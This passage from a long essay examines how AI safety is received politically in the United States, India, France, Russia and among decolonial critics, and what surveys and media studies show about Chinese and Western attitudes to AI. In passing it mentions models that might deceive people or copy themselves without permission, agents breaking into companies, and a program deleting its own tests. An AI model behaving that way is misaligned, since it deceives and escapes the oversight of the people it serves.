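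These bills are far stricter than anything in the accord. They also come from the left of the Democratic side, so Republicans who want to present AI safety as left-wing now have a real example. Sanders had separately proposed that the public own half of America's AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. A conservative who opposes that on ordinary economic grounds could become more suspicious of anything else Sanders says about AI.

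The charge that AI safety is "woke" has lost much of its force since the summer, because people now associate the word "safety" more with AI agents that break into companies than with chatbots that lecture their users. But Democrats still support strict regulation much more strongly than Republicans do, and Trump keeps telling his followers that warnings about AI come from Democrats. In early December, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, found that some Republicans had joined Democrats in proposals to slow AI down, but that there was no consensus on a bill.

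Votes in the new Congress will be better evidence than speeches of whether Republicans see AI safety as left-wing. Few Republicans are likely to support a ban on superintelligence, whatever they think of the risk. Other leading proposals would legally require independent evaluations and incident reports, which are much like what companies promised in front of Trump. If most Republicans reject even these requirements, the left-wing label will have outlasted the dispute over chatbots that produced it.

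## Reception in India, France, Russia and the Global South

Critics outside the United States object to AI safety as a foreign cause, whereas Donald Trump tells Americans it is a left-wing one. India's government puts access to AI first, French politicians and executives want to protect French companies, and Vladimir Putin dislikes the values he finds in Western models. Scholars of colonialism, mostly on the left, think rich people's fears about the future distract from the harm AI already does in poorer countries.

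### India

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) notes that it was the fourth summit in the series that began at Bletchley Park and the first in the Global South, a loose name for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India in Belgrade, 2026) argues that AI fulfils its promise only when all of humanity shares the benefits, and that countries need affordable internet connections and computing power before they can use it properly. Six of its seven headings, which the Indian hosts called chakras, cover access, growth, science, skills, social empowerment and energy efficiency. The seventh, "Secure and Trusted AI", covers dangers, and there the participants favour technical fixes, voluntary industry-led measures,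 and policies that "enable innovation".

India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called the summit a "grand success" because it had drawn more than $250 billion in infrastructure investment pledges, according to NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration* (2026). Investment is a sensible measure of success for someone who thinks the main danger is being left without AI.

The Indian case has something in common with the popular Zhihu answer that told people to secure their own lives before helping others. But the declaration's motto is "Welfare for all, Happiness of all", which many Zhihu users would consider pure shengmu. India's government also did not object in principle to work on catastrophic risk. It joined the Bletchley declaration and signed a ministers' statement in Seoul that discussed AI systems escaping human control. Its complaint is about priorities, which is consistent with accepting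 both texts in full.

The Indian researcher Amber Sinha disagreed with the government's account of its summit. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) cites his Tech Policy Press article, which drew on an Indian digital rights group's map of the agenda, to argue that the organisers talked about "democratization" but left little room for sharing power or holding anyone accountable. The summit was open to the public and recorded 600,000 participants, compared with about 100 at Bletchley, but civil society groups were missing from the main discussions on the fourth day, when the heads of the big technology companies attended. Sinha's criticism is about corporate power, so it gives little support to anyone who wants India to worry more about loss of control.

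### The decolonial critique

Decolonial theorists argue that colonial hierarchies outlived colonial rule. The Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano called this the "coloniality of power". He meant that race still affects who has authority, that former colonies still do much of the world's badly paid work, and that people treat European knowledge as universal and other knowledge as local. In 2020, Shakir Mohamed, a South African researcher at Google DeepMind, applied such ideas to AI with Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac.

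*Beyond Preference Aggregation* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) uses the theory to criticize alignment itself. The short paper, by Jingtian Zhang of a Beijing high school and Yu Lu of Zhejiang University, brings together existing work without adding new data. Zhang and Lu object to the idea that alignment means combining people's preferences into one goal, because this assumes that preferences are comparable and formed on equal terms. A worker who has known only terrible jobs may rate a merely bad one highly, and a system that learns from that rating will treat the bad job as what the worker wants.

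Zhang and Lu describe three overlapping kinds of harm:

- *Oppression* occurs when software repeats old inequalities while appearing neutral. In a Dutch scandal over childcare benefits, automated risk scores disproportionately targeted immigrant families.
- *Exploitation* occurs when poorer countries do the work and richer ones keep the profits. Companies send the rating work for RLHF to Kenya, India and the Philippines. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that some Kenyan contractors earned less than $2 an hour for reading disturbing material.
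- *Dispossession* occurs when developers choose training texts and tests that favour knowledge a computer can easily process, and other ways of knowing drop out of sight.

The Kenyan case is the most awkward for AI safety because the harm came from safety work. The contractors read violent and abusive text so that ChatGPT would not produce it. The harm is a good reason to pay and protect such workers properly, but it doesn't show that companies should stop filtering abuse.

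Zhang and Lu do not discuss human extinction. Timnit Gebru, an Ethiopian-born computer scientist, and three co-authors made the best-known criticism of the focus on future catastrophe in March 2023, in reply to the open letter asking for a six-month pause. They accused its signatories of dwelling on imaginary future dangers and ignoring what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power. They wanted regulation that would force companies to be open about their systems and answer for the results.

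A related complaint is that poorer countries get rules they did not help write. In *Global AI governance at a crossroads*, Nawar tells Arab readers that they can help draft the standards now or import rules later that ignore local priorities. The record supports him, since no African or Latin American leader signed the leaders' declaration at the 2024 summit in Seoul.

Some people in these countries think catastrophic AI risk concerns them too. In Nairobi, the Kenyan legal scholar Cecil Abungu founded the ILINA Program, which trains Africans to work on AI safety. The governments of Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda joined the Bletchley declaration, and their ministers signed the Seoul statement on loss of control. Ministers sign many statements at summits, but these three governments chose to take part, while most African governments stayed away.

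Zhang and Lu want the people most exposed to harm from AI to have the most say over it, a remedy that can also support Abungu's side. If an AI system could help somebody start a pandemic, people in countries with few hospitals would be badly exposed, so by this principle they should have a large say in how much risk is acceptable. The decolonial case for including poorer countries is therefore stronger than the case for dropping catastrophic risk from the agenda.

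This criticism does not fit easily into American politics or the Chinese use of "baizuo" as an insult. Trump calls AI safety a left-wing hoax, while Gebru and many who agree with her are on the left and consider much of it a distraction that suits rich companies. A Zhihu user could much more easily apply the insult to Zhang and Lu's "translocal solidarity" than to an engineer who tries to stop a program from deleting its tests.

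### France

France's debate about AI safety began as one about European law. The first draft of the EU's AI Act, in 2021, mainly covered uses of AI, such as sorting job applications. After ChatGPT came out, legislators added duties for companies that make general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models that might pose "systemic" risks. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed that these companies follow codes of conduct instead.

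Negotiators kept binding rules in the deal they reached that December. A few days later President Emmanuel Macron complained in Toulouse that Europe might end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented. He said France was level with Britain, which would not have such rules, and both were far behind America and China.

Mistral, a Paris start-up that makes language models, was the French company with the most at stake. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that the law should regulate uses of AI, not the underlying models. He told *The New York Times* in 2024 that talk of artificial general intelligence was really about creating God, and that as an atheist he didn't believe in it. He also worried that American models would spread American values, which he thought differed from French ones in small but important ways. Yann LeCun, the French computer scientist who was then Meta's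 chief AI scientist, told the BBC in 2023 that the fear of AI taking over the world was "preposterously ridiculous".

None of the three men quite said that catastrophic risk is an Anglo-American preoccupation that burdens French companies, though their remarks together amount to that charge. Macron's comparison even points the other way, since he envied Britain its lack of rules. LeCun, who was working for an American company, objected on technical grounds. The commercial part of the charge is much better documented than the part about foreign ideas.

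The commercial damage is also uncertain. In 2025 Mistral signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which has a chapter on safety, while Meta refused. The rules may still cost Mistral money, but the company evidently considered them acceptable.

The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA in Paris, led by Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, is the clearest French voice on the other side. In September 2025 it helped to organise an international appeal for governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines", meaning uses and behaviours that no AI system should be allowed. Segerie also writes on LessWrong, so a critic could say that he got his concern from English speakers. That would not make his arguments wrong, and French scientists get many of their ideas from papers in English.

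By then the label no longer suited the British and American governments either, as JD Vance's speech in Paris and the renaming of both countries' safety institutes had shown.

### Russia

Putin's complaint is about values, and he has repeated it for years at AI Journey, an annual conference held by the state-controlled bank Sberbank. Meduza's *'Cancellation in the digital space'* (2023) reports the speech in which he first made the case at length. He said a machine trained only on English-language data may treat Russian culture, science and music as if they didn't exist, which he called cancellation. The Associated Press, in a report carried by Newsday (2023), quoted his warning that AI built to Western standards "could be xenophobic". He wanted Russian developers to base their models on traditional values and the languages of Russia's peoples.

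By 2025 he was calling home-grown AI a matter of "value-based sovereignty". In November 2026, according to TASS's *IN BRIEF*, he said that a model trained on foreign values quietly suggests them to millions of users and so shapes their "value code".

Part of this is plausible. Western models give censored answers in Simplified Chinese because of the text they were trained on, so a model trained on little Russian text could well neglect Russian culture. But gaps in training data don't show that anyone decided to cancel Russia, and Putin offered no evidence that anyone did. "Xenophobia" is also an odd word for a conservative to use, since Western progressives use it against people like him. Chenchen Zhang found Chinese nationalists borrowing from the left in much the same way.

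Like decolonial scholars, Putin complains about Western data, but he wants the state to choose the replacement values. Zhang and Lu warn against treating any society as having one set of preferences. They point out that a well-paid programmer and a badly paid content moderator in the same country may experience AI very differently. By their account, a single "Russian" value code would hide such differences as thoroughly as a single code for all of humanity.

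Russian companies raised more practical objections when the government published a draft AI law in March 2026. The draft defined "sovereign" and "national" models as ones that Russian citizens and companies develop and train entirely in Russia, on Russian data. Meduza (2026) reports that more than 150 experts took part in the consultation. The state-controlled oil company Rosneft said the requirement was technically unworkable because there was too little relevant open data in Russian and the computing infrastructure did not yet exist. Business groups added that no existing Russian model would qualify, since all of them used foreign components or data. According to Mail.ru (2026), they also argued that basic knowledge has no nationality and that training on Russian data alone would make the models worse.

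The draft told regulators to respect "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values", including high moral ideals, strong families and the priority of the spiritual over the material. The Association of European Businesses objected that these are not legal categories, so officials can't use them to decide whether a model may go on sale. An engineer would have the same difficulty, because "strong family" is no easier to turn into a test than "fair", the word Wang Huanchao picked out in Anthropic's principles.

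In June the government made a concession by dropping the idea of banning foreign models (CNews, 2026). In July the lower house of parliament passed a revised law that kept the two categories. Critics of the revised version included the software entrepreneur Natalya Kasperskaya. According to BFM (2026), the critics objected that it failed to protect citizens' rights, used vague terms and could give the biggest companies an advantage. These critics were arguing about cost, law and competition inside Russia, and none was defending Western alignment research.

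ČT24's *Rusko v AI zaostává. Putin se bojí cizích hodnot* ("Russia is behind in AI. Putin fears foreign values") describes another problem with sovereignty. Russia's leading assistants, Yandex's Alisa and Sberbank's GigaChat, reportedly learned from Western and Chinese models, and many Russian companies run the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek on their own servers. Chinese developers have to uphold the core socialist values, so a company that avoids American values by using their models may import the Chinese Communist Party's values instead.

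Putin supports some AI safety measures. In the 2026 speech he called for limits on what AI agents may do without a human, and said that specialists called October a "black October" because of AI-driven cyberattacks. Kommersant's *Путин выступил на конференции «Сбера» AI Journey* ("Putin spoke at Sber's AI Journey conference") reports that he wanted Russia itself to control the safety and behaviour of its main models. Alignment researchers work on controlling models' behaviour, and Russia would need their methods to give a model traditional values.

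Russia also hopes to find customers for this approach. Kohanets writes in *Russia Says Its AI Lacks the Brains—but Excels at "Traditional Values"* that Russia is promoting "sovereign" AI to governments in the Global South that distrust the privacy practices and content controls of Western models. Kohanets writes for a Ukrainian outlet, which has a motive to mock Russia, but the article relies on *The Moscow Times*.

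### Four summits and their names

At the summits, governments with these different priorities competed to shape the same few pages of text. The host country and the summit's name changed each time.

| Summit | Main themes of the agreed text | Signatories | African countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Dangers of the most capable models, safety testing, shared research | 28 countries and the EU | 3 |
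| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU; ministers: 27 countries and the EU | Leaders: 0; ministers: 3 |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | Access, sustainability, jobs, AI in the public interest | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 7 |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | Access, growth, skills, voluntary sharing of tools | 87 countries, the EU and a UN fund on the embassy's list | 12 |

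*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the sources of substantial risk. China, India, Brazil and France all accepted this wording. The declaration also mentions bias, privacy and the needs of developing countries, but its plan for further work is about the most powerful models.

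The Seoul summit's title left out "safety", and the leaders gave innovation and inclusivity equal rank with safety. Yet the ministers described the dangers in more detail than anyone had at Bletchley. In the text that the Australian government published as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), they discussed models that might help terrorists make chemical or biological weapons, or might deceive people and copy themselves without permission. They planned to work out the level at which such risks would become severe before the next summit. China signed neither the leaders' text nor the ministers' text.

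Those thresholds are missing from the Paris statement. The participants praised the two earlier summits in a short paragraph and promised to keep addressing risks to "information integrity", according to the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025). The texts suggest a sharper break between Seoul and Paris, whereas CEPA's *AI summitry growth beats safety* describes a gradual shift from Bletchley to New Delhi. The New Delhi declaration went further than the Paris statement and, as CEPA points out, contains neither "risk" nor "safety".

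The hosts' differing priorities explain part of the change. Britain wanted to lead on safety, France had €109 billion of AI investment to announce, and India wanted computing power and a larger role for countries like itself. But hosts also needed willing participants, and by 2025 many governments had lost interest in restraint. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a disappointed participant's account, admits that safety advocates had expected the Bletchley process to survive a change of priorities and had underestimated how fast politics was moving after the American election.

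The US and the UK both refused to sign the Paris summit statement. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that the US disliked the emphasis on multilateral bodies and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment, while the UK wanted more on "harder questions around national security". The American objection resembles the complaint about "woke AI", but the statement had mostly dropped catastrophic risk, so Republicans could find it too progressive because of the topics that replaced AI safety.

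Both countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later, and so did Russia, which had signed none of the earlier texts. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) suggests that Washington can accept international cooperation if it is voluntary. Almost every part of the declaration includes the word "voluntary" or "non-binding", so the long list of signatories reflects how little it requires of them. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives a later total of 91 endorsing countries and organisations.

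More African countries are signing, which partly addresses the complaint about exclusion. But signing a finished text is a much smaller role than helping to write it, and Nigeria, which joined at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris, is not on the embassy's list for New Delhi.

The series also offers a rough test of the claim that talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms. If the claim were true, those harms should have gained attention once the catastrophe talk stopped. Alanoca and Okolo, who care most about present harms, found the opposite in New Delhi. They describe a panel with Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, and the journalist Karen Hao that criticised corporate control of the debate. The organisers had put it in a distant room, in the last session of the last day. By then, AI ethics and AI safety researchers, who had competed for attention in 2023, were both meeting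 at events outside the main programme.

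## What surveys and media studies show about China and the West

Surveys are a better guide to public opinion than officials, scientists and people who post a lot online. They leave little doubt that people in China are far more positive about AI than people in the United States or Western Europe. It is much harder to say whether people in China also worry less about losing control of AI, because hardly any pollster has asked them. American pollsters have asked about worry over AI for years, and the answers don't fit Donald Trump's description of that worry as a left-wing hoax.

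### Optimism about AI

Ipsos (2026), a polling company, surveyed 23,532 adults in 32 countries online between 20 March and 3 April 2026, according to Malay Mail (2026). Its questions included whether AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks, and whether they make people excited. Edelman, a public relations firm, asked blunter questions in its *Flash Poll* (2025), which surveyed about 1,000 people in each of five countries in October 2025. Respondents rated their trust in AI on a nine-point scale, and their feelings about its growing use on a five-point scale from rejecting it to embracing it.

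| Survey | Answer | China | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, spring 2026 | AI has more benefits than drawbacks | 85% | 38% | Western Europe 44% |
| Ipsos, spring 2026 | AI makes me excited | 83% | 33% | Western Europe 38% |
| Edelman, October 2025 | I trust AI | 87% | 32% | Germany 39%, UK 36% |
| Edelman, October 2025 | I embrace its growing use | 54% | 17% | Germany 16%, UK 18% |
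| Edelman, October 2025 | I reject its growing use | 10% | 49% | Germany 42%, UK 46% |

Age doesn't explain the gap between China and the United States. In Edelman's poll, 86 per cent of Chinese respondents aged 55 or over trusted AI, compared with 40 per cent of Americans under 35.

The gap isn't closing quickly either. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of AI statistics, the share of positive answers to Ipsos's question about benefits rose between 2022 and 2025 by 12 percentage points in Germany, 10 in France, 9 in China and 5 in Britain. Germany started at 37 per cent, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), so its share was still below half in 2025. Stanford took these figures from Ipsos, so they don't independently confirm Ipsos's results.

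Trust can mean different things, though. In the Ipsos survey, 79 per cent of Chinese respondents said that they do not always trust AI tools but use them anyway, the highest share among the Asia-Pacific markets it compared. Someone who thinks highly of AI as a technology may still check a chatbot's answers. People can also trust AI without being enthusiastic about it. In Edelman's Chinese sample, 87 per cent trusted AI and 54 per cent embraced its growing use, so at least 33 per cent trusted AI without embracing its growing use.

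### Jobs and the fear of missing out

In a University College London survey, fewer than one in ten Chinese respondents feared that AI would make jobs scarcer, and about a third thought it would create more high-skilled work, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). In the same month, King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reported that seven in ten people in Britain were worried about AI's economic impact and six in ten expected it to eliminate more jobs than it created. The questions differed, and people can worry about the economy without worrying about finding work, but wording probably explains only part of a gap this wide.

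People expressed more unease when Edelman made them choose between two statements. In China, 39 per cent thought it more likely that business leaders are not fully honest with employees about job cuts than that they are. But elsewhere in the poll, 83 per cent of the Chinese sample said they trusted chief executives to tell the truth about generative AI. At least 22 per cent must have given both answers, so some people who say they trust business leaders have doubts that a simple question about trust doesn't reveal.

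An essay in the magazine Asterisk uses history to explain how people could be anxious and still sound cheerful. By the end of 1999, more than 24 million Chinese workers had lost state-sector jobs, and some of their neighbours concluded that anyone who couldn't find new work was lazy or useless. The anthropologist Xiang Biao describes a "last bus" mentality, the fear that anyone who misses the current opportunity will be left behind for good. Around 2000 that opportunity was learning English, and in the late 2010s it was programming. In 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses, and in 2026 thousands queued outside technology companies to have engineers install an AI agent called OpenClaw on their phones.

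On this account, a Chinese respondent may agree that AI is beneficial much as an earlier generation agreed that English was, because nobody could do without it. The Asterisk essay accepts that some of the enthusiasm is genuine, particularly among people who prospered in the 1990s, but argues that most survey questions can't separate excitement from the belief that AI is inevitable.

The complaint is fair, but Edelman did ask one question that comes close to testing for the fear. Respondents said whether "people like me" would be left behind by generative AI or gain real advantages from it. In the poorest quarter of the Chinese sample, 36 per cent expected to be left behind, compared with 38 per cent of the *richest* quarter in Britain, 40 per cent in Germany and 47 per cent in the United States. This doesn't refute the essay, because people who believe they have already caught up might answer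 the same way. Still, if fear were the main cause of the optimistic answers, more Chinese respondents should have said they expected to be left behind.

### Optimism and support for rules

Someone who expects a lot from AI may also want the government to regulate it strictly. A University of Melbourne and KPMG survey asked about both expectations of AI and its regulation. It began in November 2024 and covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, according to the university's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*.

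The Chinese results, in the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), can support almost any story if a writer picks only one of them:

- 89 per cent expected AI to deliver a range of benefits.
- 67 per cent were concerned about negative outcomes.
- 63 per cent believed that AI needs regulation.
- 86 per cent wanted laws and action against AI-generated misinformation.
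- 10 per cent believed that the risks outweigh the benefits.

In a group of 100 people who match these figures, 89 expect benefits and 63 want regulation. Only 11 do not expect benefits, so at least 52 of those who want regulation must also expect benefits, and all 63 might. By the same reasoning, at least 75 of the 100 expect benefits and also want laws against AI misinformation.

These people don't necessarily want stricter rules than China already has. In the same survey, 69 per cent believed that current safeguards were sufficient, so at least 32 per cent thought both that AI needs regulation and that the existing safeguards are enough. Only 49 per cent were aware of any AI regulations or policies in China, so at least 20 per cent were satisfied with the safeguards without knowing of any such rules. This suggests that they generally trust the authorities, or are being polite about them.

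Satisfaction is much lower elsewhere. Worldwide, 43 per cent of the survey's respondents thought current regulation adequate, according to Jersey Finance's *Global Study*. Only 31 per cent of Americans trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly, according to AI News's summary of Stanford's 2026 report. That is the lowest share of any country in the data, where the average is 54 per cent. Americans who support regulation may be asking for protection they think they lack, while Chinese supporters may be approving of protection they think they already have.

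Interviews also suggest that strict rules can make people more optimistic about AI. In *Where are China’s AI doomers?* (2026), a *New York Times* article reprinted in The Star, some Chinese parents said they were comfortable letting their children use AI toys because the government would not permit anything harmful. Chinese optimism is therefore poor evidence that people there look down on AI safety, since some may be optimistic because they think somebody is taking care of it.

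### Extinction and loss of control

There is very little polling in China on the risk of an AI system that nobody can switch off, which people who worry about deepfakes may never have thought about. The *China x AI Reference list* (Wagner, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), a long guide to writing on Chinese AI policy, has only four entries under public opinion, and two of those draw on Ipsos's data.

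Another of the four is the most useful survey on catastrophic risk. In April 2024 Nick Corvino and Boshen Li questioned 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University, the two most prestigious universities in China. They published the results in the Jamestown Foundation's *Survey*. The students were about as optimistic as the general samples. 80 per cent agreed that AI would do more good than harm, and 7.5 per cent thought the harms could outweigh the benefits.

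Corvino and Li also asked about the most likely causes of human extinction. Misaligned AI came last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. This ranking alone doesn't show that Chinese people dismiss concerns about alignment, because the British public doesn't rank AI very high either, even though its government founded the first AI safety institute. When pollsters ask British adults, without prompting, for the three most likely causes of extinction in the next hundred years, about 9 per cent name AI, compared with 58 per cent for climate change, 42 per cent for nuclear and similar weapons and 37 per cent for pandemics.

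The students gave a different impression when asked about AI alone. In a separate summary, Corvino and Li reported that the students were most concerned about its use for surveillance, then about misinformation, with existential risk third, ahead of wealth inequality and bias. The two rankings are compatible, because a student can think nuclear war is likelier than AI to kill everyone and still rank extinction among the top concerns about AI. Their choice of surveillance as the top concern is notable because the subject is sensitive in China, and a cautious student could easily have picked something else.

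In the same survey, 60.7 per cent thought AI would not be developed safely unless China and the United States cooperated, while about 26 per cent thought it would be safe regardless. These answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that young educated Chinese people see AI safety as an American trick, although the students may have had many kinds of danger in mind.

Students at two elite universities don't represent all of China, but many of the country's future engineers and officials study there. Their views therefore matter for Lao Mein's argument, which depends on what Chinese experts believe. Their answers suggest that the next generation of experts will be optimistic about AI without regarding worry about it as absurd.

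*Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024) compares how Chinese and German participants rated the risk of things AI might do, with positive scores meaning higher risk. The Chinese participants gave AI surpassing human intelligence a score of 40 per cent, the same as AI supervising people's private lives. Misuse by criminals scored 100 per cent because every participant who responded chose the maximum. That almost never happens when many people answer, so the individual scores deserve little weight.

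The Germans considered it very risky for AI to act according to moral concepts (77.8 per cent) or to increase social justice (83.3 per cent). A Zhihu user who associates Germany with Angela Merkel's refugee policy would not expect these answers, but the study is too small to support a theory.

### Party lines

The clearest partisan difference in recent American polling concerns the race with China. The Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed US adults from 22 to 28 June 2026 and found that 54 per cent of Republicans and 34 per cent of Democrats considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. People can want their country to lead in AI and still fear the technology, so this is weak evidence of how worried either group is.

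A year earlier, in June 2025, 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats told the same pollster that they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. In previous years, Republicans had been the more concerned party. Trump's claim that fear of AI comes from "Radical Left Dumocrats" does not fit these results.

Older Edelman figures, reported by the technology site Fudzilla, show the same pattern more strongly. Trust in AI companies was 38 per cent among Democrats, 25 per cent among independents and 24 per cent among Republicans. Republicans' distrust may have come from "woke" chatbots or old quarrels with Silicon Valley rather than fear of the technology. Either way, there was no large group of Republicans who trusted AI companies and could be frightened by a left-wing campaign.

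Democrats and Republicans do differ over regulation. Among local policymakers in the United States, 79.2 per cent of Democrats and 55.5 per cent of Republicans agreed that the government should regulate AI, according to Stanford HAI's 2025 report. Support had risen in both parties since 2022. The survey covered officials rather than voters, and it predates Trump's second term. Republicans who share the worry about AI may trust the government less to address it, or give more weight to the cost to business.

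Edelman asked people in Brazil, Germany, Britain and the United States whether certain measures would make them more enthusiastic about using AI, and compared the combined answers by political leaning. An income safety net for people who lose their jobs to generative AI would do so for 63 per cent on the left, 57 per cent in the centre and 59 per cent on the right. For making employers retrain or redeploy displaced staff, the figures were 59, 54 and 60 per cent. No measure divided the groups by more than seven points. But averages over four countries can hide sharp differences within one of them, and these questions were about jobs, which worry people across the political spectrum.

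All of these surveys predate the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 and Trump's "hoax" posts in September. Voters often adopt the views of a leader they admire, so Republicans may have become less worried since then, or less willing to say they are worried. Only new polls with the same wording could show whether their answers have changed.

Nothing comparable exists for China. Edelman did not ask its Chinese respondents about their political leanings, and the country has no competing parties whose supporters' worries about AI could be compared. But Pan and Xu's survey found that Chinese people disagree about nationalism, markets and traditional values. A pollster could add a few questions about AI to a similar survey and see whether nationalists worry less about it than liberals. Until someone does, claims that AI safety is politically coded among ordinary Chinese people are based on what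 a small number of them write online.

### How far to trust the Chinese answers

International pollsters often leave out China. The London consultancy Public First questioned more than 18,000 people in 15 countries about AI, but nobody in China, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China’s AI models lead the global race but lack in trust*. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* covers 25 countries, but not China. More people in those countries were concerned than excited about AI. A median of 27 per cent trusted China to regulate AI effectively, according to AI News.

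The polls that do include China mostly question people online. Pollsters acknowledge that online panels tend to be more urban, better educated and richer than the population. Edelman describes its samples as representative by age, gender, region and ethnicity, but doesn't mention education or whether people live in cities. Rural Chinese people who rarely go online are unlikely to appear in either of the big commercial polls.

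This bias is probably too small to explain the gap with the West. Suppose the Ipsos sample, in which 85 per cent were positive about AI, represents only 60 per cent of Chinese adults, and that just 38 per cent of the rest are positive, the same share as in America. The national share would then be about 66 per cent, which is 19 points below the published figure but still well above Western Europe's 44. Even if all the unrepresented adults thought AI did more harm than good, the national share would be 51 per cent.

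Caution in answering is a more serious problem, because no calculation can correct for it. The Chinese state promotes AI as a national project, so a stranger's question about it may sound like a question about government policy. One sign of this is that the Edelman poll, which asked whether people trusted various groups to tell the truth about generative AI, left government leaders off the Chinese list. Chinese trust in the remaining groups varied little: 88 per cent trusted friends and family, 87 per cent trusted scientists and AI researchers, and 83 per cent trusted chief executives. In the United States the figures were 71, 53 and 27 per cent.

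It seems likelier that some Chinese respondents give a favourable answer to almost any question of this form, out of caution or courtesy, than that they really trust everybody. If so, the Chinese figures for trust in AI are too high by an unknown amount. The figure for scientists is still relevant to the complaint about the messenger, because Chinese respondents trusted scientists at least as much as any other group except friends and family. They would probably take a warning from Andrew Yao more seriously than one from a chief executive in California, though the poll didn't ask about foreigners.

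A list experiment would give a better idea of how much people hide. The pollster gives half the sample three harmless statements and asks how many they agree with, not which. The other half gets the same three and a sensitive one, such as "AI frightens me". If the first group agrees with 1.5 statements on average and the second with 1.9, about 40 per cent must agree with the sensitive one, though nobody has had to say so individually. Political scientists have used this method in China to measure support for the government, and it would work equally well for AI.

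Translation causes a different problem. Someone who tells a Chinese pollster that they worry about AI *anquan* may be thinking of stolen data or foreign hackers. "Alignment" is harder still, because the usual Chinese translation, *duiqi* (对齐), is an everyday word for lining things up, like text on a page, and people who don't know the technical sense have to guess. "Trust AI" is ambiguous in any language, as Asterisk points out, because it could mean trusting the technology, trusting its output or trusting that it will bring opportunities.

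Survey questions would work better if they described the danger instead of naming it. A pollster could ask how likely it is that people will one day be unable to stop an AI system from doing something harmful, and how much that worries the respondent. Neither question uses the words "safety", "risk" or "alignment", and both would translate into English, German and Chinese with little change in meaning.

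### News coverage and social media

Studies of published texts don't depend on what people are willing to tell a pollster, but they only cover what editors and moderators let through.

American news coverage of AI was less gloomy than the polls might suggest, at least before chatbots. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz studied thirty years of *New York Times* articles that mentioned AI, paying online workers to rate passages for optimism and for particular hopes and fears. They reported in 2017 that the coverage had been consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, but that worry about losing control of AI had grown. Chuan, Tsai and Cho, who analysed five major American newspapers from 2009 to 2018, found that journalists discussed benefits more often than risks but were more specific about the risks.

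For China, Zeng, Chan and Schäfer compared WeChat articles with those on the *People's Daily* website, also in the years before ChatGPT. Both mainly promoted AI's economic promise, and critical debate was rare. Technology companies with products to sell also publish on WeChat, which may be why it was not more critical than the Party's newspaper, even though anybody can open a public account there.

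Together, these studies suggest that newspapers in both countries were fairly positive about AI, but that American papers carried more criticism. The studies' figures can't simply be compared, because each team chose its own categories. A direct comparison would require the same people to apply the same categories to both languages. *Anthropomorphizing AlphaGo* is one of the few studies to do this for the Chinese and American press, but it is about a program that plays the board game Go, so it is of little help in comparing coverage of extinction risk.

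The study of 61 Chinese sources that AI Frontiers described is much more recent and covers the relevant kind of risk, but it has no English counterpart. Most of the sources were neutral about the four Western essays. American newspapers also summarise things neutrally, so nobody can tell whether the Chinese sources were unusual without classifying American articles about the same essays in the same way. That comparison would take little work, since the four essays are public and all drew a lot of comment in English.

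Censorship affects what such studies can find. According to The Star, posts about self-driving car crashes attracted a lot of attention in China before censors removed them. Suppose 30 of every 100 posts about AI express worry, and moderators delete half of those and nothing else. A researcher who collects the posts a month later will find 15 expressing worry among the remaining 85, or about 18 per cent, and will conclude that Chinese users are much calmer than they were. Collecting posts within minutes of publication would help, but it would still miss what people chose not to post.

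Deletion may also distort the mix of worries, because crashes and lost jobs embarrass companies and local officials, while TC260's own frameworks describe the danger of AI escaping human control. Users can probably write about that danger fairly freely, and the busy Zhihu threads on *AI 2027* suggest that they do. A collection of Chinese posts could therefore overrepresent fears of extinction relative to fears for taxi drivers' jobs.

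The choice of outlet or platform matters as much. A researcher who compares the *People's Daily*, a ruling party's newspaper, with *The New York Times*, a commercial one, will find differences on almost any subject. Commercial Chinese outlets are a closer match, although censors restrict them too. Online, Zhihu's well-educated users write long answers. Reddit divides its users into forums by interest, so the result depends heavily on whether the American sample comes from a forum for AI enthusiasts or one for illustrators who have lost work to AI. Sampling the most popular posts, as Chenchen Zhang did on Zhihu, adds another bias.

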